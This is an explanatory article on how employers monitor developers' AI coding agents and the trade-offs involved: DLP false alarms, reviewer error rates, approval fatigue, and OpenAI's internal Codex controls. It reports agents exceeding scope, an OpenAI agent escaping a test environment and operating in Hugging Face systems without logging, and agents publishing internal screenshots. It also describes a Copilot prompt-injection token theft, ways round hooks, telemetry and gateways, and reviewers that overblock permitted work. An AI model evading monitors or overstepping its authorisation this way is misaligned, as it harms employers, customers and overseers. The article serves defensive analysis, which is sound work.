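# Whose interests are served when employers monitor developers' AI agents

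## What a monitor on a developer's agent records, and who has a stake in it

A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is an AI system that reads files, runs commands and edits code for a software developer, often over many steps. An employer can require its developers to use such agents only under a monitor, meaning any system that records, reviews or blocks what happens while the agent works. The monitor may stop an agent from deleting a database or sending a password to the wrong place. It may also give the employer a detailed account of how each developer spends the day. Whose interests it serves depends on who sets it up, who can read what it collects, who is harmed by its errors, and who can object.

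### The agent acts under the developer's name

Earlier AI tools suggested a line or a function for the developer to accept, whereas an agent takes on a whole task. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, describe agents that plan their own approach, explore the codebase, run commands and change several files under a developer's supervision. The researchers watched 19 experienced developers work with agents on tasks such as fixing order bugs in a trading system and moving a blog to a new database, and divided the work into seven stages. During the stage they named Wait, the agent may be running commands that nobody is watching.

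The agent works in a loop. The agent program runs on the developer's machine and sends the conversation so far to a model on the AI provider's servers. The model replies with text or a request to use a tool, such as opening a file or running a command. The program carries out the request locally, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. So when the agent opens a file on a laptop, the file's contents usually go to the provider, and are sent again each time the program calls the model in the same agent session (one continuous piece of work between a developer and an agent).

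Ordinary security tools have trouble telling an agent's activity apart from the developer's own. Kovrr, a company that sells monitoring, explains why in *What OpenTelemetry Can and Cannot Tell You About Your AI Agents* (2026), its field test of five coding agents. Network inspection detects an encrypted connection to the model, which looks the same whether the agent is summarising a help file or reading a password file. Endpoint detection, which monitors the programs on a laptop, picks up a process opening a command shell, which developers' tools do all day. The identity system has already issued its login token by the time the agent acts. Kovrr concedes that it inferred these limits rather than measuring them, and that endpoint software with a good view of the command line would do better.

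According to Anthropic, Claude Code has no service account of its own in a session that a developer starts, so its event records attribute each command and file edit to that developer. If the agent wipes a database table, the log names the developer, who may have been away from their desk at the time. The security team and the developer therefore both have a reason to want a better record.

### Five places to put a monitor

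Claude Code supports monitoring in at least five places, which differ considerably in what data they capture and whether they can block actions.

Managed configuration is a set of settings that an administrator fixes and the developer cannot override, for example in a file that the company places in a system folder on every laptop. Anthropic's sample file blocks the agent from reading two files and turns off the mode that bypasses permission checks. Such rules block actions but do not record what the agent did, and they cover only what somebody thought of in advance. The file on the laptop also does not apply to sessions in Anthropic's cloud, so the employer has to deliver the policy for those sessions from Anthropic's servers. If a company sends out policy by two routes, Claude Code by default applies the higher-ranked one and skips most of the other without a warning.

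Some changes sent from the server, such as a new checking script, take effect only after the developer accepts them in a dialog. The dialog notifies developers but doesn't let them object and keep working, because, according to Anthropic, Claude Code stops if they reject the changes.

A network gateway is a server that carries all traffic between the agent and the model. Each developer signs in with a personal credential, which Anthropic says also identifies them in usage tracking. Because the whole conversation passes through the gateway, it is a good place to run data loss prevention (DLP) software, which scans files and traffic for sensitive data and then warns, logs or blocks. The scanner described in Cloudflare's *Data Loss Prevention (DLP)* reads prompts, replies, and the arguments and results of tool calls. It does not decode images or attachments that arrive as encoded text, and it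 does not follow links. When it finds a match, it either logs a flag and lets the message through, or blocks the message.

Traffic that is not addressed to the model bypasses the gateway. If the agent runs a command that uploads a file to an outside server, the file goes there directly from the laptop. The gateway handles only the model's instruction to run the command, and the scanner can catch that instruction only if it checks replies as well as requests. When Cloudflare's scanner checks a reply, it holds back the whole reply until it has finished, so the developer sees a blank screen where text would normally appear word by word.

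The agent program can run scripts, which Anthropic calls hooks, at set moments, such as when the developer submits a prompt or before and after a tool call. In an example in Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, the agent is about to delete a folder. The program passes the command to the script, which finds the text "rm -rf" and returns a denial. The program then refuses the call and gives the model the reason. Unlike a log, the script prevents the damage. But it searches only for that exact string, so the same deletion with the two option letters typed separately would get past it to the ordinary permission check. A script stores nothing unless its author makes it write or send something. Administrators can install their own scripts through managed configuration and forbid all others, and developers cannot turn the managed ones off.

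The agent software automatically sends event records, called telemetry, to a collector that the employer chooses. Each record includes the developer's email address if they have signed in with a Claude account. By default, Anthropic includes the length of each prompt but not its text, and the kind of tool used but not the command or file. Separate settings add the prompts, replies, commands and file paths, tool output, or the complete traffic with the model. Telemetry does not block any actions, and Anthropic leaves it to the employer's own security software to look for anomalies.

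Kovrr points to two weaknesses in it. The agent program writes the record about itself, and a program with telemetry switched off produces a silence that looks like a quiet week. Administrators can now lock the setting, which helps, though the account is still the agent's own. The other weakness is that the record covers what the agent attempted and not what came of it. In February 2026 the security firm Orca disclosed an attack in which a hidden instruction in a GitHub issue led GitHub's Copilot to hand over an access token with full write access to the repository. In the telemetry, by Kovrr's account, the step looked like any other completed tool call. To find the theft one needs a second record, from the system that the agent touched. (Joining the two is also what Kovrr sells, but the point does not depend on buying it.)

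Lastly, the AI provider may hold a transcript of the full session. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* describes a server-hosted transcript of each session, offered to security and compliance teams for audits and eDiscovery (the search for electronic evidence in a legal dispute). The transcript is the fullest record of the conversation, but these teams get it too late to stop anything it records. It does not cover sessions on a developer's machine under zero data retention, a contract setting under which the provider does not store session content after answering.

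Other products record different things. SenseOn, a security company that reviewed several providers' documentation, reports that Cursor, another AI coding tool, leaves prompts and generated code out of its enterprise audit log. On Amazon's and Google's cloud services, SenseOn found that recording who called the model is cheap and closer to being on by default, while recording what they typed has to be turned on. Whether content is captured is therefore mostly an administrator's decision.

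### One session through the five layers

Suppose a developer at an online shop asks an agent to fix a failing payment test. The agent opens the test, then a settings file in the same folder, to find out how the test reaches the database. The file contains the password to the production database, which holds real customers' data. The agent runs the tests, changes four lines and runs them again. Meanwhile, in the same session, the developer asks whether to eat before a medical appointment on Thursday and whether colleagues on the same grade earn more.

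| Layer | The password file | The two personal questions |
|---|---|---|
| Managed configuration | Stores nothing. A rule against reading the file can keep the password out of the session. | Stores nothing. |
| Gateway with a DLP scanner | Receives the password when the agent sends the file's contents to the model. On a match, logs a flag or blocks the request. | Receives both in full. Keeps them if the employer logs message text, and may flag the medical one if it scans for health data. |
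| Checking script | Receives the file's path before the agent opens it, and can refuse. Stores what its author chose to store. | Receives both if it also runs on prompts. |
| Telemetry, default settings | One file read, with its time, duration and size, under the developer's email address. | Two prompts, with their times and lengths. |
| Telemetry, all content switched on | The file's path and the password itself. | Both questions word for word, and the answers. |
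| Provider's transcript | The file read, and the password too where the transcript includes tool results. | Both questions word for word, and the answers. |

Anthropic publishes a ready-made script to protect settings files like this one, but the script runs before edits, and here the agent only reads the file. An employer who relied on that script alone would have received no alarm when the password went to the provider. A gateway scanner would catch the password only after the agent had read the file. Because each request includes the whole conversation, the password would also be in the next request, so a scanner set to block would probably keep blocking until the developer started a new session.

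Full telemetry copies the production password into a log store, where more people may be able to read it than could open the original file. Anthropic advises employers to add tool detail only if they have approved the collector to hold such material.

An employer can, however, record some of these details without the others. With tool detail on and prompt text off, the security team would see that the agent had opened the production settings file, but would see only the time and character count of the question about the appointment. (If the agent looked the answer up on the web, the search terms would appear in the tool details.) The gateway scanner and the transcript don't allow this separation because each captures the whole conversation. Telemetry is therefore the easiest of the three to limit to security purposes.

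Yet even the default telemetry records information about the developer's work, little of which would help anyone find a leaked password. It includes lines of code added and removed, commits, how often the developer accepted or rejected the agent's edits, and active time, which is counted separately for the developer and the program.

### The parties and what they want

Everyone connected with the hypothetical session is harmed if the password leaks. The security team has to replace it and find out who used it. Customers' records are exposed, the legal department has to write notices, and the AI provider and the monitoring vendor have an angry client. The line manager's team loses days of work, and the developer's name is on the log. The parties disagree about what else the monitor should record and who may read it.

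The security team wants a complete record with a name on every event, because it cannot know beforehand which event will matter. Kovrr argues for this by pointing to Dapper, the Google system from which this kind of telemetry descends. Dapper kept one trace in 1,024, which is enough to find a recurring slowdown but nearly useless for finding a single theft. Kovrr also recounts an actual breach in July 2026, when an OpenAI agent in an internal test broke out of its environment and worked inside the production systems of the AI company Hugging Face for about two and a half days. The agent took some 17,600 actions, having joined the internal network with a no-logging option.

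Line managers want to know what the agents cost and what the team gets for the money. The security tools already provide some of this information. Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude apps gateway for Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud* (2026) advertises both centrally enforced policy and per-user cost attribution. Attribution means linking a session or a statistic to a named employee, which investigators need as much as managers do.

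Products made for managers go further. *Security and privacy*, from the engineering analytics company DX, describes a program that collects the developer's email address, session titles and token counts. If the employer turns transcripts on, it also collects the messages, after a filter has removed the secrets and personal data it recognises. A separate model then rates each session on its requirements, steering and scope. DX says that the ratings do not measure employee performance and advises employers to look at teams before individuals. But the developer did the steering, and a manager who has both the rating and the developer's name will find that advice easy to forget. DX also warns that the filter cannot catch everything, so it might well miss a question about colleagues' pay even if it removes a production password.

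The legal department wants to be able to produce a session transcript when an auditor or a court asks for one, but it also has a reason to keep fewer of them, because an opponent in a lawsuit can ask for any transcript the company has.

Developers want protection from the agent's mistakes and from blame for them. To avoid blame, they need a record that separates what they approved from what the agent did unasked. Kovrr found that four of the five agents it tested record approvals in some form, and that Google's Gemini CLI distinguishes a person's approval from an automatic one. The fifth, GitHub's Copilot CLI, recorded none. A developer using it would have the agent's actions under their own name and nothing in the telemetry to show who allowed them. So a developer may have good reason to want more logging of actions, while still wanting the question about the appointment kept out of the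 log.

The AI provider sells to the employer, and large employers ask for control. Monitoring vendors benefit when there is more to monitor, and they may have interests beyond serving the employer. ABC News' *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (2026), an Associated Press story, cites an investigation in which researchers at Vanderbilt, Northeastern and Berkeley found that some of the most common workplace monitoring programs had shared workers' names, email addresses and other personal data with hundreds of outside data brokers and technology companies, without clearly disclosing it.

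Customers also have a stake in monitoring, although they are the furthest removed from the session. Agents routinely send source code and configuration files to model providers, and Cloudflare's *Coding agents* points out that this traffic can include customer data. A monitor serves customers if it blocks that data, but adds to their risk if it copies the data into another log. Customers will probably never learn that either has happened.

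### Four conflicts

Privacy is the clearest conflict. People type into an agent much as they would into a search engine, and a monitor that scans prompts for passwords also reads everything else in them. Employers can answer that they own the machine. Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital privacy group, told the Associated Press that workers should expect some monitoring on a machine their workplace issued. That is a fair warning, but developers still can't tell from it which of the content switches is on.

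Labour surveillance, the use of monitoring to measure and direct people at work, is older and much broader than the monitoring of coding agents. An Associated Press story published by ABC News in August 2026 says "thousands" of employers track workers' whereabouts, productivity and communications. This suggests the practice is common, but the story gives no percentage and no separate count for coding agents, so it doesn't show how many developers are monitored. Lannie Duong, a pharmacist, said her employer tracked the length of her calls and appointments, then asked in performance evaluations why she took so long with each patient. Wilneida Negrón of Coworker, a nonprofit that helps workers organise, said many employers who use such tools are open about it and involve employee boards, while others rank and score people without their knowledge.

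With coding agents, the more likely route to that outcome is function creep, which means using data collected for one purpose, such as security, for another, such as judging performance. This requires no new equipment, because the collector that stores the record of the password file also stores the developer's active time and rejected edits, which someone can retrieve with a different query.

How long that remains possible depends on the retention period, which is the time a company keeps a record before deleting it. One session can have several retention periods. According to Anthropic, Claude Code keeps a plain-text transcript on the developer's own machine for 30 days by default. Anthropic's *API and data retention* specifies that the copy open to the employer's compliance team lasts six years unless the organisation has set a finite period of its own. The longer period benefits a slow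 investigation, as well as anyone who later finds another use for the question about pay.

Overblocking means stopping so much legitimate work that the burden on developers is large compared with the harm prevented. It results from false positives, which are harmless actions that the monitor flags or blocks. How often they occur has long been a question in DLP. The payment test could easily produce one, since such tests tend to contain dummy card numbers, which a scanner may mistake for real ones. An action can also be blocked without being judged suspicious. In Claude Code's automatic mode, a classifier reviews the agent's actions, and if it fails to return a verdict, the program denies the call anyway. Anthropic notes that such a denial is not a sign that the call was unsafe. The developer bears the delay and often has no way around it. Cloudflare applies a gateway's DLP rules to every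 request that passes through it and can't exempt a single request, so a developer with a harmless dummy card number has to ask an administrator to change the rule for everyone or to set up a second gateway.

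## Data loss prevention and the cost of false alarms

DLP software flags the dummy card number in a payment test as real because it identifies sensitive data largely by its format. This problem is about twenty years older than coding agents.

The first DLP products went on sale in the early 2000s, when leaks were becoming expensive. From July 2003 California required companies to notify residents whose personal data had leaked, and every other American state later passed a similar law. At the end of 2004 the card networks agreed on a common security standard for businesses that handle card payments. By 2007 the market was big enough for the security company Symantec to offer $350 million for Vontu, one of the early DLP firms.

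### How the software recognises sensitive data

Most DLP rules match patterns. A rule for card numbers looks for a run of 16 digits and then applies a checksum, an arithmetic test that valid card numbers pass. A random 16-digit order number has a one-in-ten chance of passing. The dummy numbers that payment companies publish for testing normally pass too, because online shops' software runs the same check. The checksum therefore removes most accidental matches, but developers who test payment code with these dummy numbers can still trigger false alarms.

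Passwords and most access keys have no checksum, and patterns for them are looser. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) describes a search for real keys in a collection of people's coding conversations with AI. Pattern matching flagged 1,380 conversations, and a second filter, trained to tell real keys from placeholders, cut these to 209. The researchers read those and found actual secrets in 111, or 8% of the original matches, although the filter may also have removed some real keys.

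A merger plan or a product design has no fixed pattern to search for, so DLP software takes a fingerprint of it instead. An administrator supplies the confidential document. The software cuts the text into short overlapping runs of words, converts each run into a number called a hash, and stores the numbers. It then does the same to outgoing messages and raises an alert if enough of the numbers match. This catches a single paragraph pasted into an email. It misses a paraphrase, and it can flag a harmless contract that shares a standard confidentiality clause with the protected document.

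Newer tools also try to judge meaning, which produces another kind of false positive. *SafeGPT* (2026) describes a filter for employees' prompts to language models and reports that most of the harmless text the filter flagged consisted of internal project names and general terms for system architecture. Developers can hardly describe their work without such terms.

Companies run DLP in two places. Software on the employee's machine checks files as people print them, upload them or copy them to a USB stick. A gateway at the edge of the company network scans outgoing email and web traffic. As websites adopted HTTPS, which encrypts web traffic, the gateway could no longer read that traffic, and vendors began to sell gateways that decrypt it.

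### When the gateway decrypts web traffic

A browser trusts a website if the site presents a certificate signed by an authority on the browser's list. An employer that wants to read encrypted traffic adds its own authority to the list on every company laptop. When an employee opens a site, the employer's gateway answers in the site's place with a certificate it has just made and signed. It decrypts and scans the traffic, then opens a second encrypted connection to the real site. Employees are unlikely to notice unless they inspect the certificate. The gateway can read a session with a bank or a doctor as easily as one with a supplier, though European and American law may limit an employer's right to read employees' traffic.

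The employee's security now depends on how well the gateway builds the second connection. Durumeric, Ma and colleagues (2017), in *The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception*, measured how well such products did this. A browser opens an encrypted connection with a message listing the encryption methods it supports, and each browser's list is distinctive. If a connection is labeled as coming from Firefox but opens with a list that Firefox never sends, another program has intercepted it. The researchers applied this test to 7.75 billion connections at three places on the internet and graded the security of each intercepted connection against what the browser would have negotiated alone.

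| Where they measured | Connections intercepted | Intercepted connections that became less secure |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox update servers | 4.0% | 97% |
| Popular shopping sites | 6.2% | 32% |
| Cloudflare's network, US users | 10.9% | 54% |

Between 10% and 40% of the intercepted connections offered encryption methods that attackers knew how to break. An attacker on the same network could have forced such a connection to use one of them and read everything.

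Employers were responsible for only part of this. On the shopping sites, where the researchers could identify the product, 58% of the interception came from antivirus programs and 35% from corporate gateways. Almost half of the intercepted Firefox connections came from unidentified software on Android phones, so the 97% is weak evidence about workplaces. The results for network gateways alone are more relevant. Of those connections, 62% became less secure and 58% had severe vulnerabilities. The researchers also tested twelve corporate gateways in their default settings, and eleven exposed users to known attacks. Microsoft's did not check websites' certificates, so an employee behind it could have typed a password into an impostor's site without a warning. The twelfth earned the top grade by copying the browser's own list of encryption methods.

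These employers had bought a tool for protection and probably never learned that it made their staff easier to attack. Employees could not find out either. *HTTPS Interception Weakens TLS Security*, an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, explains that the laptop can verify only its connection to the gateway and has to rely on the gateway to verify the connection beyond it.

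The products in the study date from early 2016. Since then, TLS 1.3, a version of the encryption protocol published in 2018, has dropped the weak methods that accounted for many of the bad grades, and the major browsers have stopped accepting the oldest versions. The weakness CISA described remains wherever a gateway intercepts traffic. An employer can often configure a coding agent to send its requests openly to the company's gateway, so it doesn't need to impersonate anyone. But that gateway also holds every conversation in readable form, so developers still depend on how well someone else has secured it.

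### The arithmetic of rare harm

A monitor with a low error rate can still be wrong almost every time it blocks something. Suppose a company has 2,000 developers whose agents take 1,000,000 actions a day, and 10 of those actions are harmful. The monitor catches 80% of the harmful actions and blocks 0.5% of the harmless ones. (These numbers are invented.) Each day it blocks 8 harmful actions and about 5,000 harmless ones, or 2.5 per developer, so only about one block in 626 is correct.

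In general, if *p* is the share of actions that are harmful, *r* the share of those that the monitor catches, and *f* the share of harmless actions that it blocks, then the share of blocks that are correct is

*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Here *p* is one in 100,000, so *f* decides nearly everything. If the monitor caught all 10 harmful actions instead of 8, one block in 501 would be correct, which no developer would notice. Changes in the false positive rate matter far more:

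| Harmless actions blocked | False blocks per day | Per developer | Correct blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5% | 85,000 | 42 a day | 1 in about 10,600 |
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 2.5 a day | 1 in 626 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 every 2 days | 1 in 126 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 1 every 20 days | 1 in about 14 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 1 every 200 days | 4 in 9 |

Whether 5,000 false blocks are too many depends on how much time each one wastes. If each takes five minutes of a developer's time, the company loses 417 hours a day, or about twelve minutes per developer. The monitor makes 625 false blocks for each harmful action it stops, so it is worth using only if the average harmful action would have done more damage than the loss of 52 hours of work. A leaked customer database would do far more damage than that, and a deleted test branch far less. If the agent can recover from a false block by itself in ten seconds, the threshold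 drops to under two hours. Reducing the time lost to each false block can therefore help as much as making the monitor more accurate.

False blocks and missed leaks harm different people. A false block wastes the developer's time and may make the developer look less productive when a manager compares output, but the security team that sets the threshold loses nothing. A missed leak hurts the customers whose data is exposed and the company that has to notify them, and the security team has to explain it. The team therefore has good reason to choose a strict setting unless somebody also counts the developers' lost hours.

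Many companies have avoided the problem by running DLP in logging mode only, or by blocking on just a few narrow rules. The number is hard to establish because companies rarely publish their settings or their alerts. Logging spares the developer the interruption but prevents no leaks, and somebody has to read the log. In the invented company, 5,000 alerts at three minutes each would occupy 31 analysts full time, so most alerts would go unread. Logging also intrudes on employees' privacy in a way that blocking need not, because every false alert stores a harmless message under an employee's name and gives a colleague in security a reason to open it.

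### Scanning developers' prompts

DLP vendors and researchers have tried to improve these odds for coding agents by replacing patterns with language models. *PolicyGuard* (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026) describes a system that intercepts each prompt before it reaches the agent's model. A separate model reads the prompt along with a 106-line policy in ordinary language, and decides whether to allow the prompt, block it or send it for review. In a test on 927 prompts, the system stopped 355 of the 368 that contained something sensitive (96.5%) and wrongly stopped 17 of the other 559 (3.0%).

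In that test, 95% of the prompts the system blocked were sensitive, because four in ten of all the prompts were. Real developers presumably paste secrets much less often. If one prompt in 1,000 were sensitive (an invented figure), the same system would wrongly block 31 prompts for each one it correctly blocked.

The policy tells the model to block test credentials that follow a real format, so the test counts blocking a dummy key as a success, though the developer who pasted it would call that a false alarm. The system also blocks a prompt if the model takes more than ten seconds to answer or returns something unreadable. Park, Kim and Shim justify this by arguing that a leak is irreversible, while a false alarm "merely inconveniences the developer". That is reasonable for one false alarm, but it doesn't account for how many there will be. An employer that chose a cheaper model could get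 much worse results. With the same policy, a small model from Meta let through 36% of the sensitive prompts and blocked 15% of the harmless ones.

Other designs make a false positive less disruptive. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a payments company's gateway that sets a separate DLP policy for each use, because some teams can tolerate more false positives than others. The strictest policy blocks the request, a milder one masks the sensitive words, and the mildest replaces each value with a realistic substitute in the same format, then restores the original when the model's reply arrives. Under the mildest policy, a dummy card number would leave the company as a different dummy card number, and the developer might never notice. *SafeGPT* likewise favours warning and masking over blocking, because so many of its false positives were project names.

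### Models that approve or block each action

DLP checks what leaves the company, but an agent can also do damage inside it, such as by deleting a shared branch. The reviewing model in Claude Code's auto mode checks for both risks, so the developer does not have to approve each action. Codex has a similar setting called auto-review.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the design and reports the error rates. File reads and edits inside the project go ahead without review. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the reviewing model, which receives the developer's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot talk the reviewer into a bad decision. The reviewer first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, and its instructions are to block if in doubt. If its first answer is to block, it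 reconsiders the action with step-by-step reasoning.

Anthropic tested a quick check, alone and combined with a second check, on 10,000 real actions from its own employees' sessions. The quick check alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions, and the two together blocked 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, adding the second check raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true share missed by the two checks together could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. They also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

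If every action went through the reviewer, a 0.4% false-positive rate would give the invented company 4,000 false blocks a day. The actual number would be lower because many actions skip the reviewer, and most false blocks would cause little disruption. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries another approach. The program involves the developer only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. According to Anthropic, a false positive usually leads to a single retry.

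There is little field data on auto mode. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto included a block, which Anthropic takes as evidence that the reviewer is useful. That may be right, but the figure doesn't distinguish correct blocks from false alarms. With a false positive rate of 0.4%, false alarms alone would cause at least one block in about 10% of sessions with 25 reviewed actions.

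Independent tests have found much higher error rates. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 operations tasks, such as cancelling jobs and clearing out old files. They counted an action as out of scope if it touched anything the task did not permit.

| Reviewer | Out-of-scope actions approved | Permitted actions blocked |
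|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

The tasks were ambiguous by design, so a company should not expect these rates in daily use. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files from a range of tickets but does not mention that only the user's own files may be deleted. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files, and the reviewer approves. A human reviewer with the same information might well have approved it too. In 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule the agent broke appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read.

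Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating whose files the agent could change, and in which environment and component. Approvals of out-of-scope actions fell to between 8% and 26%, and blocks of permitted actions fell to 2% or 3%. When they gave Claude Code's reviewer a more capable model, it approved only 1 of the 24 out-of-scope actions, down from 10 in a repeat of the original test. But it did so by refusing to answer any question that reached the reasoning stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. A security team that measured only missed harm would have called this an improvement, because it would not have counted the false blocks, which rose from 23 to 134 on a separate set of 224 harmless actions.

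Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, found the same benefit from spelling out rules. His company sells a product that checks each action against a list of company rules. A longer list produces more false alarms, because any one rule that misfires interrupts the developer. If 23 rules each misfire independently on 1% of harmless actions, together they interrupt 21% of them. Beno tested models on artificial data in which many of the harmless actions were designed to look hazardous, such as a trial run of a deletion. When each rule was a single sentence, the better models interrupted between 12% and 32% of harmless actions. Adding examples of what each rule did and did not cover cut one model's rate from 30.6% to 4.8%, and that model also caught more of the hazards.

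Both results suggest that much overblocking comes from vague rules and that employers can reduce it with little effort. Developers are often the ones who know which files are theirs and which database is disposable, so a security team that writes the rules without them will probably make more of both kinds of error. But Yang and colleagues took their sentences from the answer key and did not test the partial or mistaken rules that a real company would write.

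### How developers handle approval requests

Without an automatic reviewer, the agent asks the developer for permission. This is less safe than it seems, because developers approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the rate alone is weak evidence of careless review. But users reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans, which suggests that they read plans more closely than commands.

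To find out what people miss, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with an obviously dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic sells auto mode, so it has an interest in the result. The testers also knew that the code was not their own, which may have made them careless, but carelessness seems unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

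In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was 61%. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident with agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who hadn't (70% against 43%), even after the researchers controlled for how much each developer used agents.

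In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 107 practitioners answered questions about permissions. Of these, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved them by default (they could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that constant requests defeated the purpose of a faster tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

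*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. The user had switched on automatic approval in 80 of these cases, and in 31 the approval request gave too little information, for example by naming a script without indicating what it would do.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports results more favourable to human review. Yan gave 113 people without a software background a simulated day in which an agent took 18 actions, 7 of them beyond what the user had requested. People who approved each action individually did at least as well as an automatic reviewer. Those who set rules in advance did worst, and their rate of blocking excessive actions was 20 percentage points lower than that of people who approved each one.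 They had mostly chosen "ask me" as their rule and then approved the actions when asked.

Task length may explain much of the difference from Anthropic's result. Eighteen requests are few enough to read, while developers may face hundreds. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer whose attention declines with each request, and concludes that asking more often can make a system less safe. The paper's result comes from a model rather than from observing real reviewers, but it fits the decline that Anthropic measured.

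### Getting round the checks

Developers who tire of permission requests can often switch them off. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing permission for shell commands, and nearly all of those permissions were broad enough to let the agent run practically anything. Anthropic reports that permission fatigue was also pushing engineers at Gusto towards bypassing the checks entirely.

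These shortcuts can cause leaks of their own. Claude Code saves a developer's "don't ask again" choices in a local settings file, which can end up containing secrets. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports that the security firm Apiiro found 1,122 secrets in such files in public code repositories, and another 1,160 in related places, including agent transcripts that developers had stored with their code.

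An employer can disable the bypass through managed configuration, but a frustrated developer might then switch to a personal account or an unapproved agent, which the employer doesn't monitor. Security teams often give this as a reason to keep blocking to a minimum. It is plausible, but the figures above don't establish it. They show people loosening the controls inside a tool, and they mostly concern the agent's own permission requests rather than blocks that an employer imposed. A proper test would compare the use of unapproved tools before and after a company tightened its monitoring.

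Catching unapproved agents requires another monitor, which can make the same mistakes. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) compares an agent with an ordinary program that runs the same script, opens the same shell and connects to the internet in the same pattern. A detector that judges only by behaviour has to flag both or neither. The paper's detector tells them apart by also checking whether the program is connecting to a known AI provider. The paper warns that developers will stop trusting a detector within a day if it interrupts them whenever they build their software.

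### The security teams' reply

Security teams can accept nearly all of this and still defend blocking, because one missed leak may do more harm than thousands of interruptions. The security vendor Glow described such a leak in *PixelLeak* (September 2026). It found more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations in public GitHub repositories, where coding agents had put them. The images included customers' billing records and an internal payments console, according to Heaton's *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself* (2026).

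Developers had asked their agents for before-and-after pictures of their changes. GitHub's command-line tool could not attach images to a proposed change, so the agents created public repositories for the pictures and linked to them. The developers saw the pictures they had requested and carried on. In 93% of cases the repository belonged to the employee's personal account, which a company's own checks do not cover.

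This incident strongly supports checking an agent's actions before they happen, because a person reading a log the next morning would have found the pictures already public. It gives less support to DLP as companies usually run it, because scanners that search text for passwords cannot read a screenshot. A reviewer that checked whether the agent should be creating a public repository would have been more likely to prevent the leak. Anthropic describes its own reviewer stopping an agent in a similar case, after the agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site.

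Automatic review may also interrupt developers less than approval requests do. A developer who would otherwise face dozens of requests a day is barely interrupted if an automatic reviewer makes two mistakes and the agent recovers from both by itself. For a developer who already turns the checks off or clicks through them, auto mode is probably safer and not much of a nuisance. But Anthropic concedes that it is "arguably a regression" for someone who really does read each command, and advises against using it in place of careful human review on critical systems.

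Developers' ability to overrule a mistaken block also varies. Auto mode blocks the agent from some actions, such as sending company code to an outside server, even if the developer asks for them, and an employer can block more. But Anthropic lets the developer leave auto mode or run the command by hand, so a developer who is sure the reviewer is wrong can go ahead and take responsibility. Developers can't override a DLP gateway that blocks the dummy card number.

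## How OpenAI monitors its own engineers' coding agents

OpenAI's own engineers also work under controls that they cannot override. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) gives parts of the company's Codex configuration and explains what its security team logs. OpenAI has a strong case for a mandatory monitor because its agents could do unusual damage. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the agents can read the code behind some of OpenAI's safeguards and in some cases could try to change it. OpenAI also sells Codex to other employers, so it has a commercial interest in making the controls look effective and painless.

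### Limits on what the agent can do

Codex runs its commands in a sandbox, where the operating system restricts what they can access. OpenAI allows one mode in which the agent can only read files and another in which it can also change files in the project and in the engineer's development folder. OpenAI's configuration blocks a third mode, which has no sandbox.

The sandbox does little to stop an agent from reading files. In the earlier example, Codex could still open the file with the production password, and the password would go to the model. At OpenAI, the employer also runs the model, so the password would at least stay inside the company. Another employer with the same configuration would send it to OpenAI.

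OpenAI lets the agents connect to expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. The published sample allows OpenAI's own addresses and a Microsoft login page, and blocks Pastebin, a site for sharing text. Web searches return pages from OpenAI's own index instead of live websites. This makes the agents less likely to come across hidden instructions, although OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* still advises users not to trust the results.

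A list of addresses would probably not have prevented PixelLeak, in which agents published internal screenshots on GitHub, because engineers need GitHub for ordinary work. Rules for commands are more useful in such a case. OpenAI's rules let the agent look at proposed code changes on GitHub and read server logs without approval, while certain dangerous commands require approval or do not run at all. The published sample does not list creating a public repository as a permitted command, so that would probably need approval.

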